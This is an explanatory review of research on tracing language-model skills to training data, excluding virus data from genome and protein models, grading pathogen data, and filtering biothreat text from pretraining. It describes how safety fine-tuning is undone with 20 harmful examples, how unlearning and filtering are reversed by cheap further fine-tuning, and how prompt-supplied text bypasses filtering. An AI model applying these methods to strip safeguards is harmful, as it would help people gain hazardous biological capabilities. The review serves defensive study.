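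Their explanation is that a network represents the words it has read in its lower layers and forms its predictions in its upper layers, so learning to predict a name after an office does little to help it predict the office after the name. They caution that influence functions describe small changes around the finished model, so real training might still connect the two orders. A document that states a fact can therefore get a low score when the query puts the fact in the reverse order, so it would be sensible for anyone tracing a skill to phrase each query in several ways.

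EK-FAC can also divide a document's score among its tokens, because a document's gradient is the sum of the gradients at each token. One phrase or sentence often accounted for most of the score. When a handful of tokens had nearly all of it, the text usually looked irrelevant to the query, and Grosse and colleagues marked it as spurious without knowing whether the method had made an error. Scores for single tokens are also hard to interpret, because the gradient at one token depends on the text around it and the network may gather information from a whole sentence at a punctuation mark. Even so, the uneven scores suggest that a document is a coarse unit for tracing a skill, which matters for the later work on filtering by token.

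### Facts and methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how models learn facts with how they learn to reason. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored the same 5 million documents for both. These documents, 2.5 billion tokens in total, were sampled from across the whole pretraining run.

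Each model got 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain and the year a particular library opened. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points, the smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger model also solved linear equations. The query was the model's full answer, including its working.

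Ruis and colleagues found the answers to 55% of the factual questions stated in the 500 most influential documents for the smaller model, and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Some answers were in the sample but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents below the top 500 that contained the result of a step.

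Text that showed how to do the calculation ranked highly for reasoning questions. Documents that explained how to find the slope of a line, in code or in equations, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern. For factual questions, each document usually influenced only one answer.

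Ruis and colleagues also compared the sizes of the influence scores, each divided by the amount of information in the answer. A single document usually had less influence on answers that required reasoning than on factual answers. They concluded that the models reason by applying methods learned from many documents, instead of retrieving an answer from the training data.

If hazardous skills follow the same pattern, a developer might be able to trace knowledge of particular facts about a pathogen to relatively few documents and remove them. The general ability to plan an experiment or work out why it failed may come from a great deal of ordinary scientific text, which a developer could not remove without also losing neighbouring knowledge. This is an extrapolation, because neither Grosse and colleagues nor Ruis and colleagues tested a hazardous skill, and school mathematics is very different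 from laboratory work.

Some of Ruis and colleagues' own results also complicate the contrast. In the larger model, the top documents held a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what one would expect. They suggest that this could be noise, or that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. The slope documents in the larger model's top 100 were also only eight different documents, used repeatedly. A few documents that show a method may rank highly even if the model would have learned the method without them. Only retraining could settle that, and Ruis and colleagues could not retrain these models from scratch.

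### TrackStar

Both studies scored only a sample of the pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) scored all of it for a model with 8 billion parameters. The data was C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Like TRAK, the paper's method, TrackStar, uses a random matrix to shrink each passage's gradient, in this case to 65,536 numbers. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes but could be reused for any later query.

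TrackStar makes three corrections to the gradients. With P for the random matrix, it describes a text z by

g(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (∇L(z, θ) / √V)

V holds the average squared gradient of each parameter. Dividing by its square root keeps a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the result. The training software already tracks V, so this adds little computation.

R serves the same purpose as the curvature matrix H. It describes which combinations of gradients are common, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) reduces their weight. Chang and colleagues estimated R partly from the training passages and partly from the queries. All their queries followed fixed templates, such as "X is located in the following country", and when they left the queries out of the estimate, many of the top passages merely resembled the template.

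The last correction, which made the largest difference, scales g(z) and g(q) to length one before multiplying them. Without it, long and irrelevant passages ranked highest because their gradients were large. Because of this scaling, a TrackStar score no longer estimates how far the loss would change, and can only be used to rank passages.

### Text that states a fact and text that teaches it

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 5,415 facts in the C4 corpus and in 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. For each fact, they checked whether any of the ten highest-ranked texts stated it. They also measured how much more likely the right answer became when the finished model took one more training step on one of those texts.

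They also tested two methods that don't use the language model: BM25, the keyword search that Park and colleagues had compared with TRAK, and Gecko, a model that finds texts with similar meanings.

| Method | Wikipedia: fact stated in top ten | Wikipedia: change in probability | C4: fact stated in top ten | C4: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
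| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.1% | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding texts that stated the fact, but the texts TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model. Even Wikipedia sentences automatically labeled in the dataset as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52%, although some of those labels are wrong. TRAK, which did well in Park and colleagues' tests, failed completely. It had worked when Chang and colleagues gave it only 300 wrong sentences per fact to search through, so success on a small set of candidates is weak evidence that a method will work on a real corpus.

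The measure of influence, one extra training step on a text, somewhat favours TrackStar because it is close to what gradient methods compute. It also measures the effect of adding a text rather than leaving it out. However, Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained a smaller model without the selected texts, so the measure alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Many of the influential passages contained clues that helped the model guess well. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. For a question about the city where an Ethiopian man died, the top passage was a biography of a professor with the same first name. Other passages only gave the model more exposure to the answer word. Some were noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

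The gap narrowed as models gained parameters and training, with TrackStar's top texts becoming more likely to state the fact. But the largest model answered only 32% of the questions in the full dataset correctly, far fewer than a current model would, so it is hard to know how large the gap is today.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the effect of removing the text that states a fact. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact the first had learned, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half, unless that half was too common. Accuracy on the facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Part of the reason is that removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a plausible wrong answer to other questions, so the new model gained some facts while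 it lost others. The search for names may also have missed some sentences.

Sindlinger and colleagues then examined which sentences influence functions would have ranked as most influential for 261 facts that the model did lose. On average, 66% of the top ten sentences for each fact mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both halves.

Park and colleagues' results already suggested that filtering by subject could leave text like this in the corpus. Selecting text by influence could instead remove a large amount of text that only makes a right answer easier to guess, which could damage the model's knowledge of related subjects for little gain in safety.

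### Do influence functions work on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argued that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples and about 230 harmless ones, which was enough to make the models comply with most harmful requests. They then used the harmful answers as queries and checked whether each method ranked a harmful training example first.

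Picking at random would succeed 8% of the time. The methods based on influence functions succeeded between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time for Llama 2, and between 10% and 21% for Mistral. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations on the query with those on each training example, succeeded at least 96% of the time for both models. It was also better at matching test examples to training examples of the same type, and at finding training examples with a hidden trigger phrase.

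Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the damping constant can be much larger than the curvature in a large model, so dividing by the curvature has almost no effect and leaves only the product of the two gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores were unstable across checkpoints. Third, and most basically, influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not match changes in behaviour. In their experiment, harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, but only the harmful fine-tuning undid the model's safety training.

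The third objection is weaker than it looks. The formula multiplies the change an example makes to the parameters by the query's gradient, so two examples that move the parameters equally far can get very different scores. The first objection is sound for the methods that Li and colleagues tested, which did little better with a curvature correction than without one. But they did not test EK-FAC, which beat the uncorrected product of gradients in Grosse and colleagues' checks. They also fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. Most of their tests count a retrieved example as correct if it belongs to the same category as the query, which favors methods that measure similarity. Their results are harder to dismiss in the tests where they fine-tuned models on the examples that each method selected, because the simpler method's selection again worked better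 on two of three datasets.

Ruis and colleagues' retraining tests answer part of the criticism. They fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on encyclopedia text, then again without the 300 examples that EK-FAC ranked highest. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, rose to 23.05, compared with 22.45 when they removed examples chosen by the product of gradients and 22.15 when they removed examples at random. Removing EK-FAC's choices also lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning and reading tests more than either alternative did. So the scores carry information about cause and effect, and the curvature correction helps. These tests removed only fine-tuning data, not pretraining data.

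Later tests on small models trained from scratch have given mixed results. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn 15 rules of grammar. The model did worse when they removed the most influential of the sentences that did not directly show a rule than when they removed the same number at random. The retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time.

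Sindlinger and colleagues used filters to remove the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern, then trained a new model on the rest. They looked only at test questions that the original model got right and the new one got wrong, and checked whether influence methods would have found the removed sentences. For one pattern, removed sentences made up to 86% of the top ten results, but the filter had probably missed some examples, because the new model still scored above chance on that pattern. For another pattern the share was only 30%, although BM25 found the removed sentences perfectly. For facts it was at most 35%. A method closely related to EK-FAC was the most consistent, TrackStar was slightly better on facts, and the plain product of gradients was the worst. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

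Scores can also vary when the model stays the same. Kreer and colleagues sometimes got different results when they ran EK-FAC twice with the same settings on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The top-ranked texts were also poor matches for the query, though the researchers searched only 400 texts, which may not have included anything relevant.

No newer method has fully replaced those of 2023 and 2024. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still uses EK-FAC for all its influence scores, calling it a practical compromise between compute and accuracy. Sindlinger and colleagues name two newer methods, SOURCE and MAGIC, that follow the training run more closely and should estimate the effect of retraining more accurately, but both are hard to scale to many queries. Researchers also use EK-FAC and TrackStar as baselines for newer methods, including in the biosecurity research of 2025 and 2026.

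## Genome and protein models trained without virus data, 2024 to 2026

Developers need keywords or a classifier to find suspect data in text. Databases of genes and proteins are easier to filter because they record which organism each sequence came from. Developers used these records to leave viral sequences out of the training data for two well-known biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2.

### What a sequence model learns

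Biological sequence models learn from strings of letters, much as language models do. DNA has four letters, called bases, and proteins have twenty, called amino acids. A genome model such as Evo 2 predicts the next base, while ESM3 and similar protein models predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the protein. Living things pass on sequences that work, so a model that predicts these sequences well has learned much of what a gene needs to work. A mutation that makes a sequence much less likely under the model often damages the gene. These models can also write new sequences. *From prompts to genomes* notes that genome language models have produced viable bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Biosecurity researchers worry that a model with the same skill for human viruses could help someone predict or design a more transmissible variant.

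### What the developers left out

The company EvolutionaryScale trained several versions of ESM3, with up to 98 billion parameters, and released the parameters of one with 1.4 billion. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers removed data related to viruses from this version's training data. They also removed some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

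Evo 2 is a genome model from the Arc Institute, Stanford, NVIDIA and other organisations. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single base. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept bacteriophages and the genomes of the animals and plants that those viruses infect. Anyone can download the model and its training data.

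### What the models could no longer do

Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses in three ways. They plotted the results without stating the values.

The first test measured perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means that a model predicts DNA no better than random guessing among the four bases. Evo 2's perplexity was higher on viruses from the government list than on bacteriophages or on viruses that do not cause disease.

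For the second test, they collected 18 datasets in which laboratories had measured how mutations affect proteins from viruses that infect humans. They found no correlation between these measurements and the likelihoods Evo 2 gave to the mutated sequences. In the third test, they gave the model part of a viral protein and had it write the rest, and the result was effectively random.

Evo 2 did well on other organisms. It was competitive with leading protein models at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins. Without any training on labelled variants, it could also separate harmful from harmless variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

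Knowledge closest to the excluded material did get worse, because the developers excluded viruses by the host they infect rather than by how dangerous they are. One of the 18 datasets covers the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which introduces a language model for virology, says that technical and biosafety challenges have limited the field's use of the ESM and Evo models.

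Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training data noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus-related benchmarks.

### Whether the missing data explains the result

ESM3 provides something fairly close to a proper data ablation, because EvolutionaryScale also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version on data that included viruses. Evo 2 has no comparable version trained with viral data. Brixi and colleagues instead compared its performance on different organisms, but viruses might be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

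Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) show in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that this problem is serious. They tested ESMC, a later relative of ESM3. ESMC's training data included viruses. Guessing uniformly among the 20 amino acids gives a perplexity of 20.

| Proteins tested on the 600-million-parameter ESMC | Median perplexity |
|---|---|
| From cellular organisms, published before the model's release | 3.2 |
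| From cellular organisms, published after its release | 5.3 |
| From viruses | 15.3 |

ESMC predicted viral proteins poorly despite having viruses in its training data, and it predicted cellular proteins fairly well even when they were too new to be in that data. This is partly because the training data contained 119 times as many groups of similar proteins from cellular organisms as from viruses. Viral proteins also evolve under different constraints. Evo 2 would therefore probably have had a higher perplexity on viruses than on bacteria even if Brixi and colleagues had left the viruses in its training data.

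Bacteriophages are a better comparison, since they are also viruses and Evo 2 trained on them. But this comparison is imperfect too. Bigot and colleagues tested a model that had trained on all the viruses in their study, and bacteriophages were the closest of those viruses to cellular organisms.

In later tests on Evo 2, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found that further training on virus data restored some of the model's predictive skill, including on viruses outside that data (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* adds that some harmful knowledge may have been in the model's internal layers even before this training.

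The first of these findings is good evidence that the missing data was at least part of the cause, because the skill improved when the data was added back. The size of the effect is still unknown. Measuring it would require a second Evo 2 trained the same way but with virus data included, and people concerned about the skill would not want to release that model.

### What related sequences supplied

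Bigot and colleagues found that ESM3's open version captures some information about viral proteins even though it was trained without them. They compared its internal representations of natural proteins with those of random sequences and of real proteins whose amino acids they had shuffled. The main direction of variation ran from cellular proteins through viral proteins to the shuffled and random sequences, and it closely followed perplexity. The model therefore represented viral proteins as unusual, but more protein-like than those sequences. It must have learned this from cellular proteins, probably because all proteins are subject to some of the same physical constraints.

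Some viruses also have closer relatives among cellular organisms. Retroviruses copy their genetic material with an enzyme that also occurs in mobile pieces of DNA in animal and plant genomes. Bigot and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why larger versions of ESMC became much better at predicting retroviruses. The share of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5, a level typical of cellular proteins, rose from about 5% in the 300-million-parameter model to 17% in the 6-billion-parameter model. For retroviruses and for papillomaviruses, it rose by roughly 60 percentage points, while predictions for several other virus families hardly improved. ESMC was also trained on viruses, so these results can't show how much it learned from the cellular relatives alone.

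Evo 2's corpus probably contains some virus-derived DNA under other labels. Viruses have left fragments of their genomes in their hosts' DNA over evolutionary time. *Deep mining reveals the diversity of endogenous viral elements in vertebrate genomes* searched for fragments from two large groups of viruses and found 2,040 in 295 vertebrates. It also found 17 sequences from ordinary viruses in the genome files, which a filter based on the organism's name would miss. Metagenomes, which are DNA from samples that mix many organisms, such as seawater or gut contents, made up 24% of the data in Evo 2's main training phase, and their labels are less reliable.

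These leftovers cannot have taught Evo 2 much, given its poor results on human viruses. By contrast, when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that stated certain facts from a language model's training data, the model kept most of its accuracy on those facts. Ordinary text contains paraphrases and indirect clues from which a model can learn a removed fact, but there is no equivalent for a virus protein with no close relative in the remaining data. Success in removing virus skills from genome models is therefore weak evidence that filtering will work as well on text.

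### Grading data by the skill it confers

The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 chose to leave virus data out of training, but other developers can choose differently. ESMC, whose training data included viruses, is now openly available (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026). Bloomfield and colleagues want public rules to replace these separate decisions. They propose restricting the most hazardous data before it reaches any developer, arguing that computing power and code are now easy to get, while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce.

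The proposal, from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Fordham, Stanford, Oxford and RAND, defines five Biosecurity Data Levels. The level depends on what an AI system could learn from the data, and each level includes the safeguards of the one below it.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | None |
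| 1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who used the data |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families that infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes a variant worse than the natural virus, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

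At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to both private companies and government-funded scientists.

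Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write instead that these researchers supported data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. They say the levels are meant to help design such controls.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading the models instead of the data. Access would depend on each tool's risk level and on checks of who the user is. This would not help with a model that people have already downloaded.

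### How strong the evidence for the grades is

Bloomfield and colleagues cite the exclusion of virus data from ESM3 and Evo 2, and the further training of Evo 2, as evidence that virus data gives models hazardous skills. All three results concern viral sequences, which belong to level 1 unless they come with information about what the virus does. None tests the effect of training on the laboratory measurements that the higher levels restrict most tightly.

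The case for the higher levels rests on an assumption that cells and organisms are too complex for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. If so, models would need data that links sequences to measured traits. This is plausible, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. They call the scheme a set of hypotheses and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. They also ask for experiments that include or exclude particular datasets and measure the effect on a model's skills. Such data ablations could be done at a much smaller scale than Evo 2.

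The definitions are also hard to apply, because each level above 0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules for using the same phrase, which leaves scientists to make vague and subjective judgements. They expect the Pathogen Data Board to replace it with objective criteria, such as named virus families and quantities of data, but those criteria will be hard to write.

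### Objections from people who use the data

Public-health researchers use the kind of data the upper levels would restrict. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes how two teams combined a protein model with SARS-CoV-2 data to study how the virus was evolving. One team used measurements of how well variants spread and evaded antibodies.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal raises the concern that it could slow the response to an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would address this by lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help during an outbreak if someone declares it quickly, but it would help less with research done before the outbreak. COVID-19 vaccine designers relied on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses,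 and that work would have had to go through the normal approval process.

That process could be slow. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that scientists have called some of the committees' decisions arbitrary. They propose guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They also want Congress to fund the secure computers, since small laboratories could not afford them.

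Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design researchers, said in a response to the US standards agency NIST that it did not expect a consensus on which safeguards work best, including limits on training data. US policy also favours using more training data. Axios points to the Genesis Mission, a White House programme announced in late 2025 to train AI systems on very large scientific datasets.

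The framework is also limited to newly created data. Most of the virus sequences that Evo 2's developers left out are already in public databases, so restricting new ones at level 1 would do little to stop a developer from training on viruses. The proposal makes more sense for detailed measurements that laboratories have not yet made, but no one has yet tested whether training on those measurements gives a model a hazardous skill.

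## Pretraining language models without biothreat text, 2025

Unlearning takes far less compute than pretraining a new model on filtered data, but by 2025 several groups had shown that the usual methods leave most of the unwanted knowledge in the model, and that a little more training brings it back. This is the main reason researchers turned to the pretraining corpus.

### Why unlearning was not enough

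The unlearning method that Li, Pan and colleagues introduced with WMDP is called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as its input. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to make the following sum small:

‖activations on forget text − c × u‖² + α × ‖activations on retain text − original activations‖²

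Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how large the activations should be, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the activations for every text on the hazardous subject towards the same meaningless direction, so the later layers get no useful information from them. The second term keeps the activations for other text as they were.

RMU's training objective doesn't require the model to lose the facts stored in its parameters. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that further training can easily remove it. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that this applied to RMU when they recovered most of the hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples.

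Deeb and Roger (2024) ran a more careful test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on a second group of such facts that could not be inferred from the first. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so those facts must still have been in the parameters.

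This is a serious problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also monitor users and block requests. Once the parameters are public, the developer can't do either, and can't recall the copies.

### How the filter worked

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues released in August 2025, tested the idea that an attacker cannot uncover knowledge a model never learned. Anthropic was running a similar experiment at the time. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, using the same design and training settings and varying only the data. The version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026 has the same main figures and some additional tests.

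The filter had two stages. In the first, another language model, Llama 3.3, listed the technical terms in 15,231 papers from the biology forget set of WMDP and then checked that each term was relevant. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them.

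The list was crude and included words as broad as "bioinformatics". In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the hazardous subject, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were about that subject.

The second stage, a classifier built on the small language model ModernBERT, read only the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on the WMDP papers and on general biology papers. Since facts from a paper can also appear on the web in other forms, they added versions of the papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. They also added ordinary web pages, which Llama 3.3 had labelled. They set the classifier to reject a document if it rated any part more than about 1% likely to be hazardous.

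They compared two main versions of the filter:

- **The strong filter** used only the keyword list and removed every flagged document. This took out 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- **The weak filter** was the same in pretraining. In annealing, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and rejected about half of them, or 4.96% of all annealing documents.

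With the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the rejected annealing documents with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Most of this text was presumably harmless biology and medicine. They wanted to keep the share of scientific text about the same so that the model would still learn general science.

O'Brien and colleagues published a few random samples of what the classifier had rejected from the annealing data. The samples include a paper on hepatitis B patients, a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting computer code from copying. The team acknowledges that the filters probably removed a lot of harmless text. They did not measure how much, because that would have meant labelling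 a large sample of the corpus by hand.

### Shortcuts in the test

A model can often do well on WMDP without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Their unfiltered model scored only 53%, so a model could have lost all of its hazardous knowledge and still scored almost as high.

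O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they gave three other language models the answer options without the questions. These models still scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers dropped those 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

Second, they made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. The model gets the question without the options. The researchers calculate the probability the model gives each of the four answers as a continuation, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model can't compare the options, so clues such as relative length are much less useful. Guessing still scores 25%. They left out questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

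The shortcuts seem to depend partly on knowledge of biology. On the 405 dropped questions, the unfiltered model scored 73%, while the weakly and strongly filtered models scored 57% and 49%. If these questions had required only test-taking tricks, filtering should have made little difference. Some of them are probably easy for a model trained on a lot of biology text, since it can pick the option that sounds like a true statement.

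Filtering might also have removed practice questions along with the biology, leaving the models worse at taking exams. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and the model with the weak filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so lack of practice doesn't explain the lower scores.

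### What the filtered models knew

The general average in this table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading: PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

| Model | WMDP biology, robust subset | WMDP biology, fill-in | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

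Both filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the fill-in questions. On the robust subset, they scored 9 and 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 18 points above for the unfiltered model. Chance alone would rarely produce scores that high on 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a blog post that their best filters brought WMDP scores close to random guessing, but this is a fair description of only the fill-in results. The filtered models' remaining points could come from shortcuts that survived the cleaning, or from knowledge that lets a model recognise a right answer but is too weak to make it the most probable continuation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

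The weak filter did not visibly harm general abilities. Its higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, where scores varied a lot between models for no obvious reason. Without LAMBADA, the averages are 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one. The strong filter may have slightly reduced general abilities, mainly on MMLU, but each filter had only one training run.

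Removing more than 8% of the documents did surprisingly little harm. This also surprised O'Brien and colleagues, who concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. However, these tests mostly cover subjects far from biology. The team plotted high school and college biology scores without stating the values, and reported no separate scores for virology or medical genetics. A developer who wants a model useful to doctors would need to know much more about what the filtered model had lost.

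The models were also weak by the standards of the time. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so they could spend the rest of their budget on filtered models. Llama 3.1, an open model of similar size, scored 72%.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the papers in the WMDP forget set. This is a hard test because experts drew the WMDP questions from these papers. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack they found in comparable studies lasted 3,000 steps.

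All the models improved, but the filtered ones still ended with lower scores than the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method they used for comparison, failed after a small fraction of this training. It also failed when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, an attack that requires no hazardous text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

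These results fit the idea that an unlearned model still contains the hazardous knowledge, while a filtered model lacks it. An attacker can recover the knowledge from an unlearned model with almost any fine-tuning, but adding it to a filtered model takes a good deal of relevant text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also report that attackers can quickly undo unlearning and that filtering is more resistant. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

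Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training tokens. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $170 at $5 per processor-hour, the price used in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. O'Brien and colleagues had a contract worth $476,000 for their pretraining runs. They acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for very little money. A later study restored filtered knowledge with a much smaller budget.

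They answer that attackers may lack good data rather than computation. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. This argument has some merit, but the WMDP figure includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public database. As the team acknowledges, nobody knows how an attacker's effort in collecting data relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

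The team's blog post claims resistance, not robustness, and says that filtering would not withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. This is more accurate than the University of Oxford news release, in which Stephen Casper, who led the tests of attacks, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

### Hazardous text in the prompt

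Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set and had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. A model saw only the question in the closed-book version of the test, but also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

A filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstracts. So the filter had removed facts about the subject but left most of the model's ability to read a technical text about it. This is roughly what one would expect from Ruis and colleagues' finding that models learn general methods from many different documents. But this was a limited test of that ability, because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer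 using the abstract. A model could pass by finding the right sentence, whereas planning an experiment from a set of papers would be much harder.

This weakness matters in practice because many models can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, so the model might add little. That seems right when one abstract answers the question. It is less convincing when the hard part is understanding the text or combining several sources, because a capable model could help with both.

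The same result could be an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train one model without the hazardous text and give it access to a restricted library only when the user is a verified researcher.

### Adding circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, like RMU, alters the model's activations. It trains a small set of added parameters at several layers to leave the activations on retain text unchanged and to make those on forget text orthogonal to the original ones. RMU instead pushes the activations on forget text towards one fixed direction. Both methods disrupt the model's processing of text about the hazardous subject.

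Circuit breaking can help where filtering can't. A filtered model with circuit breaking did badly on the open-book test, even though the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking also did better than filtering when the prompt included 16 solved questions, and combining the two gave more protection than filtering alone. The combination also helped against attacks that directly alter the model's activations. Those attacks had been surprisingly effective against filtered models on the multiple-choice questions.

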